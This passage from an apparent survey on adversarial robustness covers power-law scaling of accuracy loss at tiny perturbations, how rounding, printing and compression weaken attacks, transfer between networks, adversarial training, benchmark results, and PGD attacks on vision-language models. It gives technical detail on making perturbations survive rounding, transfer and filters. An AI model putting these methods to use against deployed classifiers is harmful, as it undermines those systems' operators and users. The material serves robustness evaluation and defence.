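This section gives all values of ε in steps of 1/255. Most of the tests described so far start at one or two steps. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2017) tested small fractions of a step. An ordinary image file can't store changes that small, but a tester can feed them directly to a network. Tests at this scale show how many images lie right next to a decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the label changes.

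### The power law

Cubuk and colleagues measured the drop in accuracy under attack. At small ε it closely followed a power law:

drop in accuracy = A × ε^B

A and B are constants for a given model and attack. B was similar across very different models, but it depended on the attack.

| Attack | Models | B |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ImageNet models, ε below 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| FGSM | MNIST models | 0.9 to 1.2 |
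| FGSM | 32-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, ε up to 1 | 0.99 |
| FGSM with an L2 limit | Fully connected MNIST network | 1.1 |
| PGD, 20 iterations | Fully connected MNIST network | 1.3 |
| One step towards the least likely class | ImageNet models | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| One step towards the least likely class | MNIST and CIFAR-10 models | 1.8 to 2.5 |

Doubling ε multiplies the drop by about 1.9 if B is 0.9 and by 2.5 if B is 1.3. For the attack that targets the least likely class, the factor is between 3.5 and 5.7.

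A linear MNIST model follows the same law, so depth isn't the cause. A power law also appears when the classes are meaningless. Cubuk and colleagues shuffled the MNIST labels at random and trained a network until it had memorised every training label. FGSM on the training images again produced a power law, with B at 1.2, although the network had learned nothing that would help it classify new digits.

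### Deriving the law from the logits

The derivation uses the L2 version of FGSM, which moves the image a distance ε along the gradient of the loss. Number the classes by their logits on the clean image, so that h₁ is the highest and h₂ the second highest. If the perturbation is small, each logit changes in proportion to ε:

hⱼ(after) ≈ hⱼ + ε × Γⱼ

Γⱼ is the rate at which the attack changes logit j. In matrix form, Γ = JᵀJδ / ‖Jδ‖₂, where J contains the derivative of each logit with respect to each pixel value, and δ contains the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. Jδ is the gradient that FGSM uses.

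Class j overtakes the top class once the gap h₁ − hⱼ has closed, which happens at

εⱼ = (h₁ − hⱼ) / (Γⱼ − Γ₁)

The label changes at the smallest positive εⱼ. Suppose an image has logits of 12, 11 and 9.5, and each unit of ε lowers the first by 6 and raises the other two by 4. The gaps of 1 and 2.5 then shrink by 10 per unit of ε. The second class catches up with the first at ε = 0.1 and the third at 0.25, so the label changes at 0.1.

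To get from one image to a whole test set, Cubuk and colleagues ignore every class below second place and assume that the gap closes at the same average rate v on every image. An attack of size ε then succeeds on every image whose top two logits are within vε of each other. If the gaps have a density ρ near zero (the share of images per unit of gap), the success rate is

success rate ≈ ρ × v × ε

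This is a power law with B = 1 and A = ρv. With v = 10 and ρ = 0.1, an ε of 0.2 closes every gap up to 2 and fools the model on about 20% of the images.

The result requires ρ to be greater than zero, so the top two logits must be almost tied for some images. Cubuk and colleagues show that this happens if the logits are independent random draws from one distribution. The second-highest draw is then about as likely to land just below the highest as slightly further down. The third-highest is much less likely to land close to the highest, because two draws must then land there. In general, the density of the gap between the highest and jth-highest logits scales as the gap to the power j − 2, which is constant when j is 2.

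### How well the assumptions hold

The derivation assumes that the model classifies every clean image correctly. No real model does, but B hardly changed between models with very different clean accuracy.

The law relies on a linear approximation that is accurate at small ε. Cubuk and colleagues compared the predicted and actual ε at which the label changed for every MNIST test image, and the two agreed more closely as ε shrank. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) also found that linear predictions of an attack's effect closely matched experiments.

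Ignoring the lower-ranked classes has little effect, because the second-ranked class was the first to catch up with the top class in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks, even with ε as high as 50.

The assumption of a single closing rate v is less realistic. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) argues that an attack changes large gaps much more than small ones. But the law can still hold if the rate varies, because only the nearly tied images matter at tiny ε, and v can stand for their average rate. Cubuk and colleagues used one rate for all images, and their predicted distances still correlated strongly with the actual ones.

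Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, tested the link between logit gap and distance on adversarially trained CIFAR models. They used an attack to estimate the minimum distance of all 10,000 test images, then compared the rankings by distance and by logit gap. The rank correlation was strong for nearly every model, reaching 0.86. It was much weaker for two CIFAR-10 models, so for them a small gap is a poor sign that an image is easy to attack.

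The independence assumption is false, since a network computes all its logits from the same features. But its main prediction, that the density of the top-two gap is roughly constant near zero, held in every model that Cubuk and colleagues examined. For lower-placed classes, the density fell towards zero as predicted, though often not at the predicted power, probably because the logits are correlated.

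The law holds under much weaker assumptions than independence, so its "universality" is less mysterious than the paper suggests. Any smooth distribution of distances with a non-zero density at zero gives a success rate that starts out proportional to ε. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (Bungert and Stinson, 2022) proves a version of this for two classes. The extra errors equal ε times a quantity that tends, as ε shrinks, to the size of the boundary weighted by the density of inputs along it. In one dimension, if inputs have density ρ on both sides of a boundary, a share 2ρε of them lies within ε of it. The theorem assumes that inputs occur everywhere. If an empty band separated the classes and the boundary ran through its middle, no attack would succeed until ε reached half the band's width.

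It is unclear whether natural images leave such a band. *Fast convergence rates of deep neural networks for classification* (2018) blended CIFAR-10 photographs of cats and dogs and found that the intermediate blends looked unrealistic, which suggests that few real images lie between the two classes. This is weak evidence, because blending is only one way to cross from one class to the other. Even if the band exists, a trained network's boundary need not lie in it. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that the average distance from images to the boundary shrank as accuracy rose during training. The nearly tied images may therefore result more from where the boundary lies than from ambiguity in the pictures.

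The same mechanism appears outside image classification. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) studies language models whose weights have been compressed to save memory. Compression slightly disturbs the logits for the next word, though this disturbance is random noise rather than an attack. The paper derives that the share of top choices that change is proportional to the size of the disturbance times the density of the top-two gap at zero.

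### The larger exponent for the least likely class

Cubuk and colleagues call the exponent for the least-likely-class attack anomalous, and their derivation doesn't cover it. Their counting method may explain the anomaly, because this attack never uses the true label and can therefore correct mistakes as well as cause them. FGSM uses the true label and always pushes the prediction away from the right answer.

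If a model's top two classes are almost tied on 100 images, and one of the two is always correct, the model labels about 50 of the images correctly. A tiny perturbation chosen without using the true label makes some right answers wrong and about as many wrong answers right, so accuracy barely changes. Accuracy falls only because the top class is right slightly more often than the second, and this advantage grows in proportion to the gap between them. The number of images whose predicted label the perturbation can change also grows in proportion to its size, ε, so the net drop in accuracy grows as ε².

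If this is correct, the anomaly is due as much to how success is measured as to the attack. A success rate that counts only images the model originally classified correctly would have an exponent closer to 1.

### Scaling a measured drop

At an ε of 0.2, every ImageNet model in the study lost between 10 and 25 points of accuracy. Suppose a model with 80% clean accuracy loses 20 points at that size. With B equal to 1, the expected drop at an ε of 0.02 is

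20 × (0.02 / 0.2)¹ = 2 points

The success rate falls from 25% to 2.5%. The drop would be 2.5 points if B were 0.9 and 1 point if B were 1.3. With 1,000 test images, a drop of 2 points has a margin of error of about ±0.9 points, so a test of that size at a perturbation size of 0.02 is too small to estimate B with any precision.

The law has no threshold below which every image is safe. If B is 1, the same model would still fail on about one image in 1,000 at an ε of 0.001.

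The law soon fails as ε increases. At an ε of 2, it predicts an impossible drop of 200 points, so the curve must bend well before then. FGSM's plateau on Inception v3 had already begun at an ε of 2.

### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

*Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) provides a rough check on newer architectures. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and learns which patches to combine, while an MLP-Mixer processes the patches with simple fully connected layers. The researchers attacked ten undefended ImageNet models at an ε of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 3.

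The reported success rates include images that the models misclassified before the attack. The table subtracts those errors and gives the value of B that would fit the drops at perturbation sizes 0.1 and 0.3.

| Model | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | B | PGD, 0.1 | PGD, 0.3 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 9.8 | 29.4 | 1.00 | 13.3 | 54.3 | 1.28 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 13.9 | 35.5 | 0.85 | 15.7 | 49.6 | 1.05 |
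| Mixer-L/16 | 16.7 | 31.8 | 0.59 | 21.1 | 47.3 | 0.73 |
| ResNet-50 | 20.5 | 56.1 | 0.92 | 28.8 | 79.3 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 25.7 | 58.9 | 0.75 | 29.8 | 73.7 | 0.82 |

Across all ten models, B ranges from 0.59 to 1.02 for FGSM and from 0.72 to 1.28 for PGD. These values are broadly compatible with a drop that starts proportional to ε and then levels off. But two points can't establish a power law, and 0.3 is already beyond the range in which Cubuk and colleagues found one on ImageNet. Tests at 0.01 and 0.03 would be more informative.

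Subtracting the clean error rate also reverses a result from Benz and colleagues, who report that some transformers and Mixers look less robust than convolutional networks at an ε of 0.1, although they are more robust at larger sizes. PGD gives an error rate of 41.1% for Mixer-L/16 and 35.8% for ResNet-50 at this size. But Mixer-L/16 was wrong on 20% of the clean images and ResNet-50 on only 7%, so the attack added 21.1 points to the error rate of Mixer-L/16 and 28.8 to that of ResNet-50. It added less to the error rate of every transformer and Mixer in the study than to that of any convolutional network.

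### Two regimes

Cubuk and colleagues propose that adversarial errors arise in two ways. At tiny ε, the drop in accuracy comes from images for which the model's top two classes were already nearly tied. At larger ε, the drop depends on how the model behaves further from the original image, and under a one-step attack it eventually stops growing.

The distinction is useful, but the plateau is due more to one-step attacks than to the models. At an ε of 3, the undefended models that Benz and colleagues tested had error rates of 67% to 98% under FGSM and over 99% under PGD. The second regime therefore matters mainly for adversarially trained models, which can still classify many images correctly at an ε of 8.

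Cubuk and colleagues tested models trained on one-step adversarial examples, a method with its own weaknesses, and found that the training helped for ε between 0.2 and 32 but made little difference below 0.2. At ε = 0.2, an undefended NASNet-A, an architecture found by automated search, lost less accuracy than adversarially trained versions of Inception v3 and Inception-ResNet v2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the architectures differ and NASNet-A also had the best clean accuracy in the study. It does show that adversarial training doesn't guarantee an advantage at tiny ε.

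Cubuk and colleagues also tried to reduce the number of near ties directly by penalising the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the probabilities are spread over several classes. This widened the gaps on MNIST and left fewer images with gaps near zero, but the shape of the distribution there stayed the same. The model became more robust to white-box attacks, but black-box attacks worked about as well as before.

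The formula A = ρv helps explain why wider gaps between logits may achieve little. Doubling every logit doubles the gaps and halves ρ, but it also doubles v, so A stays the same and no image moves further from the boundary. Larger logits also shrink the gradient of cross-entropy, so part of the white-box improvement may have come from a weaker attack.

### What a test at one size can hide

As ε approaches zero, every model's robust accuracy approaches its clean accuracy, so a low success rate at a tiny ε is not evidence of a defence. By the scaling above, ImageNet models that lose 10 to 25 points of accuracy at ε = 0.2 would lose about 1 to 2.5 points at ε = 0.02, with or without adversarial training. A 2-point drop at ε = 0.02 is evidence of a defence only if an undefended model of the same design loses more.

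A result at a large ε gives only a lower limit on accuracy at smaller sizes. If a model truly withstands 8 steps on 45% of images, it also withstands every smaller size on at least those images, but the result doesn't show at what size the other images failed. Two models with 85% clean accuracy could both have 45% robust accuracy at 8 steps, yet one might lose 20 points by 0.2 steps and the other only 2 points. An FGSM result doesn't give even a lower limit, because images misclassified at a small ε can regain the correct label as ε grows.

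Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, found such differences among small CIFAR-10 networks. The table gives the networks' error rates under PGD, including errors on clean images.

| Training method | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | 38% | 68% | 92% |
| Robust loss (KW) | 43% | 57% | 73% |
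| Margin penalty with adversarial training | 42% | 63% | 84% |
| Margin penalty for several norms | 54% | 74% | 91% |

Adversarial training had the lowest error rate of the four defences at a perturbation size of 1 step and the highest at 8 steps, so the choice of test size could make it look like the best or the worst. Risse and colleagues checked 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them gave results for only one size.

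Training against perturbations of one size can also change the error curve near that size. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, Risse and colleagues saw the curve change slope at about the ε used in training. They suggest that training may have moved the decision boundary just beyond the tested limit, which would lower the reported error without making the model much more stable in general.

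The ranking of more recent defences also changes with perturbation size. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ranked 30 such defences at ten perturbation sizes with AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that RobustBench uses. Over that range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved at least five places under the L2 norm, and all ten ImageNet models moved at least two under the L∞ norm. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of L∞ curves that crossed beyond the usual limit, so most of the L∞ reordering probably happens at smaller sizes.

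They propose to rank defences by the area under the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε. This avoids choosing a single ε but, like AttackBench's optimality score, gives little weight to the smallest perturbations. A tester who wants to know how many images lie next to the boundary still has to plot the curve at small ε separately, preferably on logarithmic axes, where a power law appears as a straight line with slope B.

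## Rounding, compression and transfer of small perturbations

An attack that minimises distance stops as soon as the label changes, so its adversarial examples lie just past the decision boundary. In the two-class example used for L-BFGS, the label changed at a distance of 2 and the search ended at 2.02. Shortening that perturbation by 1% restores the original label. A perturbation of length 3 could lose almost a third of its length and still change the label.

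Saving an image to a file, compressing it, or printing and photographing it can weaken a perturbation in this way. Testing the image on a different network has a similar effect, because that network's decision boundary lies in a slightly different place.

### Rounding to whole steps

Most attacks compute fractional pixel values, which ordinary image files can't store. A program that saves the image can round each value to the nearest whole number or truncate it by dropping the fraction. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) points out that the saved image may therefore get a different label from the image the attack produced.

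| Change made by the attack | Exact value | Rounded | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 | 100.3 | 100 | 100 |
| −0.3 | 99.7 | 100 | 99 |
| +0.7 | 100.7 | 101 | 100 |
| −0.7 | 99.3 | 99 | 99 |

FGSM changes every pixel value by the same amount, so rounding affects them all alike. Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) explain in *What if Adversarial Samples were Digital Images?* that rounding removes the perturbation if ε is below half the step between adjacent pixel values. If ε is between half a step and one step, rounding enlarges the perturbation to a full step. An FGSM image made at ε = 0.7 therefore becomes an image at ε = 1 once saved, which exceeds the test's limit.

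Other attacks change some values more than others. Suppose an attack changes 1,000 pixel values by 0.3 steps and ten by 0.7 steps, and all affect the logits equally. The changes add up to 307 steps before rounding and 10 afterwards. Bonnet and colleagues calculated that, for perturbations in a random direction on 299 × 299 pixel images, rounding shrinks the perturbation if its root-mean-square change is below about 0.28 steps, and removes very small perturbations almost entirely.

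A changed image must differ from the original by at least one step under the L∞ norm to be valid. Smaller perturbations are possible under the L2 norm. For example, changing a quarter of the pixel values by one step gives a root-mean-square change of half a step.

### Attacks that output valid images

Carlini and Wagner ignore the restriction to whole-number pixel values while their attack runs, then round the result to the nearest valid image. If rounding weakens the attack, they repair it with a greedy search that changes one pixel value at a time. This search never failed in their experiments, and their published success rates include the effect of rounding.

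"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" reports that an ImageNet image could be given any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. This changes a value by one step, so 100 becomes 101 and 101 becomes 100, and nobody could see the difference. But one step can't always have been enough to produce a chosen label, because the paper's L∞ attack needed an average of about 1.5 steps for a random target and 2.5 for the least likely class.

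Bonnet and colleagues found that 88% of 25 papers on adversarial attacks from two 2019 computer-vision conferences proposed attacks whose outputs weren't valid images. They argue that this misjudges what an attacker can do, because someone trying to fool a social network's classifier has to upload an image file and can't feed fractional pixel values directly into the model. The objection is fair for claims about real attacks, but fractional inputs are still useful for measuring minimum distances.

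Their own method takes the output of any attack and decides for each pixel value whether to round it up or down:

1. It starts by rounding every value towards the original image, which keeps the perturbation small but usually undoes the attack.
2. It computes the gradient at the attacked image and ranks the pixel values by how much rounding the other way would help the attack for each unit of added distortion.
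3. It uses a binary search to find how far down this ranking it must go to fool the network. On ImageNet this takes at most 18 checks.

In tests on 1,000 ImageNet images with an undefended ResNet-18, plain rounding ruined FGSM, BIM, an L2 version of PGD, and Carlini and Wagner's attack at small perturbation sizes. With the new method, all four did almost as well as they had with fractional values. FGSM's success rate was even about 10 percentage points higher than with fractional values at a root-mean-square change of 0.4 steps, probably because the method computes a second gradient, which corrects some of FGSM's mistakes.

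*DMS* (2024) also uses the gradient to choose how to round each value. In a second paper, *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020) rank the changes by how easily statistical tests could detect them. They take this measure from steganography, the practice of hiding messages in images, and conclude that steganography helps attackers more than defenders.

Another solution is to round during the attack. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) introduced boundary projection, which quickly crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to shorten the perturbation. They compared attacks on Inception v3 with and without rounding, allowing each attack 100 gradient computations per image. The table gives the success rates within an L2 limit of 1, which on these images is a root-mean-square change of about half a step.

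| Attack | Fractional values | Whole steps |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 version | 61% | 0% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 23% | 0% |
| DDN | 99% | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 100% | 100% |

Images from the first two attacks were rounded only at the end, without Carlini and Wagner's greedy repair. DDN and boundary projection round after every iteration, so the next iteration can correct the effects of rounding. When Zhang and colleagues rounded the output of boundary projection only at the end, the average L2 norm of the perturbations was 1.43, compared with 0.32 when they rounded at every iteration.

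Rounding barely affected the results for MNIST and CIFAR-10. Those images have far fewer pixel values than larger images, so a perturbation that fools the network changes each value by more. Rounding therefore matters most for large images and undefended networks, where the smallest perturbations are spread over the most values.

### Printing, photographing and compressing

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate to measure how many adversarial examples stop working after a change to the image. It covers only images that the network classified correctly at first and misclassified after the attack:

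destruction rate = images that regain the correct label / images that the attack fooled

If an attack fools a network on 60 images and the network labels 24 of them correctly after compression, the destruction rate is 40%.

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in normal indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page. Software used codes printed in the corners of each page to straighten the photograph and cut out the images, which Inception v3 then classified. Each experiment used 102 images. They chose the images at random in one series of experiments, and in the other used only images on which the attack had worked and the network gave its wrong answer a probability of at least 0.8. The table gives the destruction rates for top-1 errors.

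| Attack and images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random | 61% | 47% | 33% | 13% |
| BIM, random | 72% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| Least likely class, random | 82% | 90% | 86% | 72% |
| FGSM, selected | 50% | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| BIM, selected | 81% | 78% | 65% | 60% |
| Least likely class, selected | 93% | 92% | 89% | 88% |

Smaller perturbations were generally easier to destroy. For random images, each rate is based on only about 40 to 80 successful attacks, so many have a margin of error of more than 10 percentage points. The gap between FGSM and the least-likely-class attack is much too large to be due to chance.

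Photographing the images reversed the ranking of the two attacks. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class attack cut accuracy on the digital images from 80.4% to 9.8%, but it had almost no effect in the photographs, where accuracy was 76.8% on clean images and 75.8% on adversarial ones. FGSM at ε = 16 was weaker on the digital images, but it cut accuracy in the photographs from 79.8% to 36.4%.

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that FGSM examples survived better because the many-step attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. FGSM also moves every pixel value by the full ε, while BIM may leave some values closer to the original.

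The selected images show that closeness to the boundary isn't the only cause of fragility. BIM continues after the label changes, and the network was very confident in its wrong answers on these images. Yet photographing them destroyed even more of the BIM examples than in the random series. Kurakin and colleagues think an attack may reach such high confidence by fitting its changes closely to the exact pixel values. If so, high confidence in the wrong label is a poor guide to whether the attack will still work after the image is photographed.

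They also applied simpler changes to 1,000 images attacked at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and BIM examples and fewer than 20% of those aimed at the least likely class. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to save space, destroyed many more, reaching 80% to 90% for the many-step attacks. None of the changes destroyed every adversarial example.

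Distance from the camera matters too. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) attacked an object detector. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

| Attack | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 78% | 82% |
| BIM | 32% | 86% |
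| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |

Even large perturbations, such as FGSM's with an ε of 51 steps, often failed here. But the detector found only 28 of the 100 clean signs at 1.5 m, so the second column apparently rests on very few images. Lu and colleagues also made the attacks without allowing for changes in distance. They ask whether an attacker could design a sign that works from most viewpoints, which their experiment can't answer.

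### Transfer to another network

A minimal perturbation for one network may be too small to cross another network's decision boundary. If the first network's boundary is 2 away and the second's is 2.6 away in the same direction, a perturbation of length 2.02 fools only the first network, but a longer one can fool both.

Szegedy and colleagues tested on MNIST whether perturbations made for one network also cause errors in others. They split the training images into two halves and trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, while B was larger. They made minimal perturbations of the test images for each network, then ran the other two networks on the perturbed images. They also tested the perturbations after enlarging them to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, or about 26 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale.

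| Made for | Tested on | Error, minimal (about 0.06) | Error, enlarged to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A | 6.25% | 96% |
| B | C | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | 8.2% | 50% |

All the networks had an error rate of about 2% on clean images, and random noise of 0.1 raised it to less than 3%. The minimal perturbations therefore transferred only a little, but the same patterns became far more effective when enlarged by about two thirds. Szegedy and colleagues describe the enlargement as 40%, which doesn't match their figures. Transfer was also much better between networks trained on the same half of the data.

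In their 2017 work on momentum, Dong and colleagues measured how transfer depends on ε by attacking Inception v3 with ε from 1 to 40 steps and testing the images on both that network and ResNet-152. BIM's success rate on ResNet-152 grew roughly in proportion to ε. In a separate test at ε = 16, BIM fooled ResNet-152 on 16.2% of the images, so proportional scaling would give only about 4% at ε = 4. Replayed examples like DEEPSEC's are therefore especially misleading at small ε.

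FGSM examples often transferred to other networks better than BIM examples did, just as they had survived photography better. At ε = 16, FGSM images made for Inception v3 fooled the three other undefended networks 25% to 28% of the time, compared with 16% to 23% for BIM images. BIM's transfer rate also fell as Dong and colleagues increased the number of iterations from 1 to 10. They compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns details of its training data that don't apply elsewhere. Here, the attack fits details of one network that other networks don't share.

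Adversarial images transfer better to other networks when they are made against several networks at once. Dong and colleagues averaged the logits of three networks and ran BIM on the average. The resulting images fooled Inception v3, which wasn't one of the three, 72.1% of the time, compared with 27% to 38% for BIM images made against any one of the three. Adding momentum to the combined attack raised its success rate to 87.9%.

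### Testing a filter

A filter that cleans up images before classification can look like a strong defence if it is tested only with minimal attacks. Suppose a filter removes 10% of any perturbation, and the attacker of the two-class model may move the image by up to 3. A minimal attack stops at 2.02, the filter cuts this to 1.82, and the original label returns. But the attacker could instead move the image by 2.3, which is within the limit and leaves 2.07 after filtering, enough to change the label.

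Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting, κ (kappa), that provides a margin against later changes to the image. The attack continues until the target class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ. They used κ = 0 when measuring minimum distances, which gives the smallest perturbations but leaves no margin.

Within the same L2 limit, rounding reduced the success rate of PGD from 61% to 0%, but boundary projection, which allows for rounding, still succeeded on every image. Bonnet and colleagues remark that checking for fractional pixel values would block most published attacks. Such a check would have a destruction rate near 100% against those attacks, but it would not stop an attacker who saves images with integer pixel values.

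A high destruction rate therefore applies only to the adversarial examples in the test. Kurakin and colleagues likewise call the success rates on their photographs a lower bound on what an attack designed for the camera could achieve. A proper test of a filter needs an attack that takes the filter into account and uses the full ε. Several published defences based on filtering or compression failed against such attacks.

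The filter in the example raises the distance needed to change the label from 2 to about 2.22, so it would stop every attack with a limit between those two values. For an undefended ImageNet network tested at ε = 4, a similar proportional gain would protect only images with minimum distances between 3.6 and 4 steps. Hardly any images are in that range, since PGD fools such a network on almost every image at ε = 1.

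## Success rates against adversarially trained and recent models

An undefended ImageNet network has an adversarial example within 4/255 of almost every image, so a useful defence has to move the decision boundary a long way. Adversarial training comes closest, and nearly every model near the top of RobustBench uses it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples. Mądry and colleagues instead used examples from PGD, a many-step attack, and the best current models build on their method.

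### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images low. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss within ε low:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here x is a training image, y is its label and δ is the perturbation. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current model, and the outer minimisation is a weight update. Bartoldson and colleagues alternate between the two on CIFAR-10:

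1. They draw a batch of labelled images.
2. They hold the weights fixed and attack each image with ten PGD steps of 2/255 from a random start, never moving a pixel value by more than 8/255.
3. They hold the perturbed images fixed, keep the original labels, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
4. They draw the next batch and attack it afresh, because the weights have changed.

Their loss, TRADES, also counts performance on the clean images. A setting called β controls how much weight the perturbed images get.

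Step 3 treats each perturbation as a constant, although the perturbation that maximises the loss depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, when the weights change slightly, the maximum loss changes at the same rate as the loss with that perturbation held fixed. The theorem assumes that the attack has found the true maximum, but PGD finds only an approximate one.

### Why the lower success rate is real

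If the inner attack always found the perturbation with the highest loss, a low training loss would prove that few training images had adversarial examples within ε. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.07 would therefore mean that at most about 10% of the training images had such an example.

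Training against an imperfect attack can lower the loss either by removing adversarial examples or by making the loss surface so irregular that the attack no longer finds them. One-step training is prone to the second outcome. Ten-step PGD from a random start is much harder to defeat this way, and other attacks confirm that training against it removes most adversarial examples. Bartoldson and colleagues trained against ten-step PGD, and AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, lowers their model's accuracy by only about one point more than 40-step PGD does. The original defence by Mądry and colleagues also held up in a 2018 retest of published defences.

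An invented example shows what can change inside the model. Labels are +1 or −1. Each image has one strong input, also +1 or −1, that matches the label 90% of the time. It also has 100 faint inputs, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the label, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.1. The sum of the faint inputs averages 3 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 1, so a model that uses this sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attack with ε = 0.06 can shift the sum by 6 in the opposite direction, which makes the model wrong 99.9% of the time. A model that uses only the strong input is right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a change of 0.06 can't reverse the sign of an input that is +1 or −1.

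Ordinary training favours the faint inputs because they give the lower loss on clean images, while adversarial training favours the strong input. The adversarially trained model is harder to attack, but its accuracy on clean images is nearly ten percentage points lower.

### The best published results

Croce and colleagues list downloadable models with their robust accuracy. In May 2026 a network by Bartoldson and colleagues led the CIFAR-10 table at 8/255. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network with 94 layers, each 16 times the basic width. The sizes of smaller networks in the same family suggest that it has about 365 million weights. It trained on 500 million samples, with seven images from a diffusion model (an image generator) for every real CIFAR-10 image.

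In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) report a higher robust accuracy with a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, also trained mainly on generated images.

The top model in the ImageNet table at 4/255 comes from *MIMIR* (2023), which trains a network to reconstruct partly hidden images and then trains it adversarially. The model is a Swin-L, a transformer with about 200 million weights. Its robust accuracy was measured with AutoAttack on 5,000 validation images.

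| Model | Dataset and ε | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 21.3% |
| ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% | 21.7% |
| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 94.78% | 0.00% | 100% |
| Swin-L (*MIMIR*) | ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 24.1% |
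| Undefended ResNet-50 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 76.52% | 0.00% | 100% |

The transformer has the higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the attack's success rate against it is also slightly higher. The transformer classifies more clean images correctly, and the attack causes it to misclassify some of these additional images.

A much larger ImageNet model outperforms every model in that table. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, trained a vision transformer with a billion weights on about a billion captioned images from the web. It reached 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, 11.4 points above the previous record. Even if its clean accuracy equalled the 91.0% of the best undefended models, the attack's success rate would be only 22%.

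*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead ranks MeanSparse first on both datasets. MeanSparse modifies a trained network to remove small variations in its internal features. Bunzel reports robust accuracy of 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, while the table by Croce and colleagues lists the same clean accuracies but robust accuracies of only 73.10% and 58.92%. The figures probably differ because Bunzel uses results from AutoAttack alone, whereas RobustBench uses the lowest accuracy that any valid attack has achieved, including attacks designed for one particular model. On CIFAR-10, this difference raises the attack success rate against MeanSparse from 19.6% to 21.9%, so it no longer ranks first.

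### Undefended transformers and vision-language models

Newer architectures offer little protection without adversarial training. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) tested ViT-S/16, a small vision transformer with 77.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet. At an ε of 0.001, about a quarter of the step between adjacent pixel values, AutoAttack cut its accuracy to 48.1%, a success rate of 38%. The same attack left ShuffleNet, a compact convolutional network, with 6.1% accuracy.

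The transformer's advantage soon disappears as ε grows. In tests by Benz and colleagues, PGD fooled undefended transformers almost every time at ε = 3/255. AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all the undefended classifiers in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) to less than 10%. The study used a weaker combination of FGSM and PGD for its main comparison, because AutoAttack left almost no differences between classifiers to measure.

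Measured success rates have been much lower for vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, ran untargeted white-box PGD on LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, with each model answering 500 questions about photographs. The "share lost" is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which equals the success rate if the attack corrects no wrong answers.

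| ε, in steps of 1/255 | LLaVA accuracy | Share lost | Llama accuracy | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4% | – | 42.8% | – |
| 2 | 80.4% | 8% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 8 | 79.0% | 10% | 33.0% | 23% |
| 16 | 76.8% | 12% | 36.2% | 15% |
| 128 | 67.4% | 23% | 37.4% | 13% |
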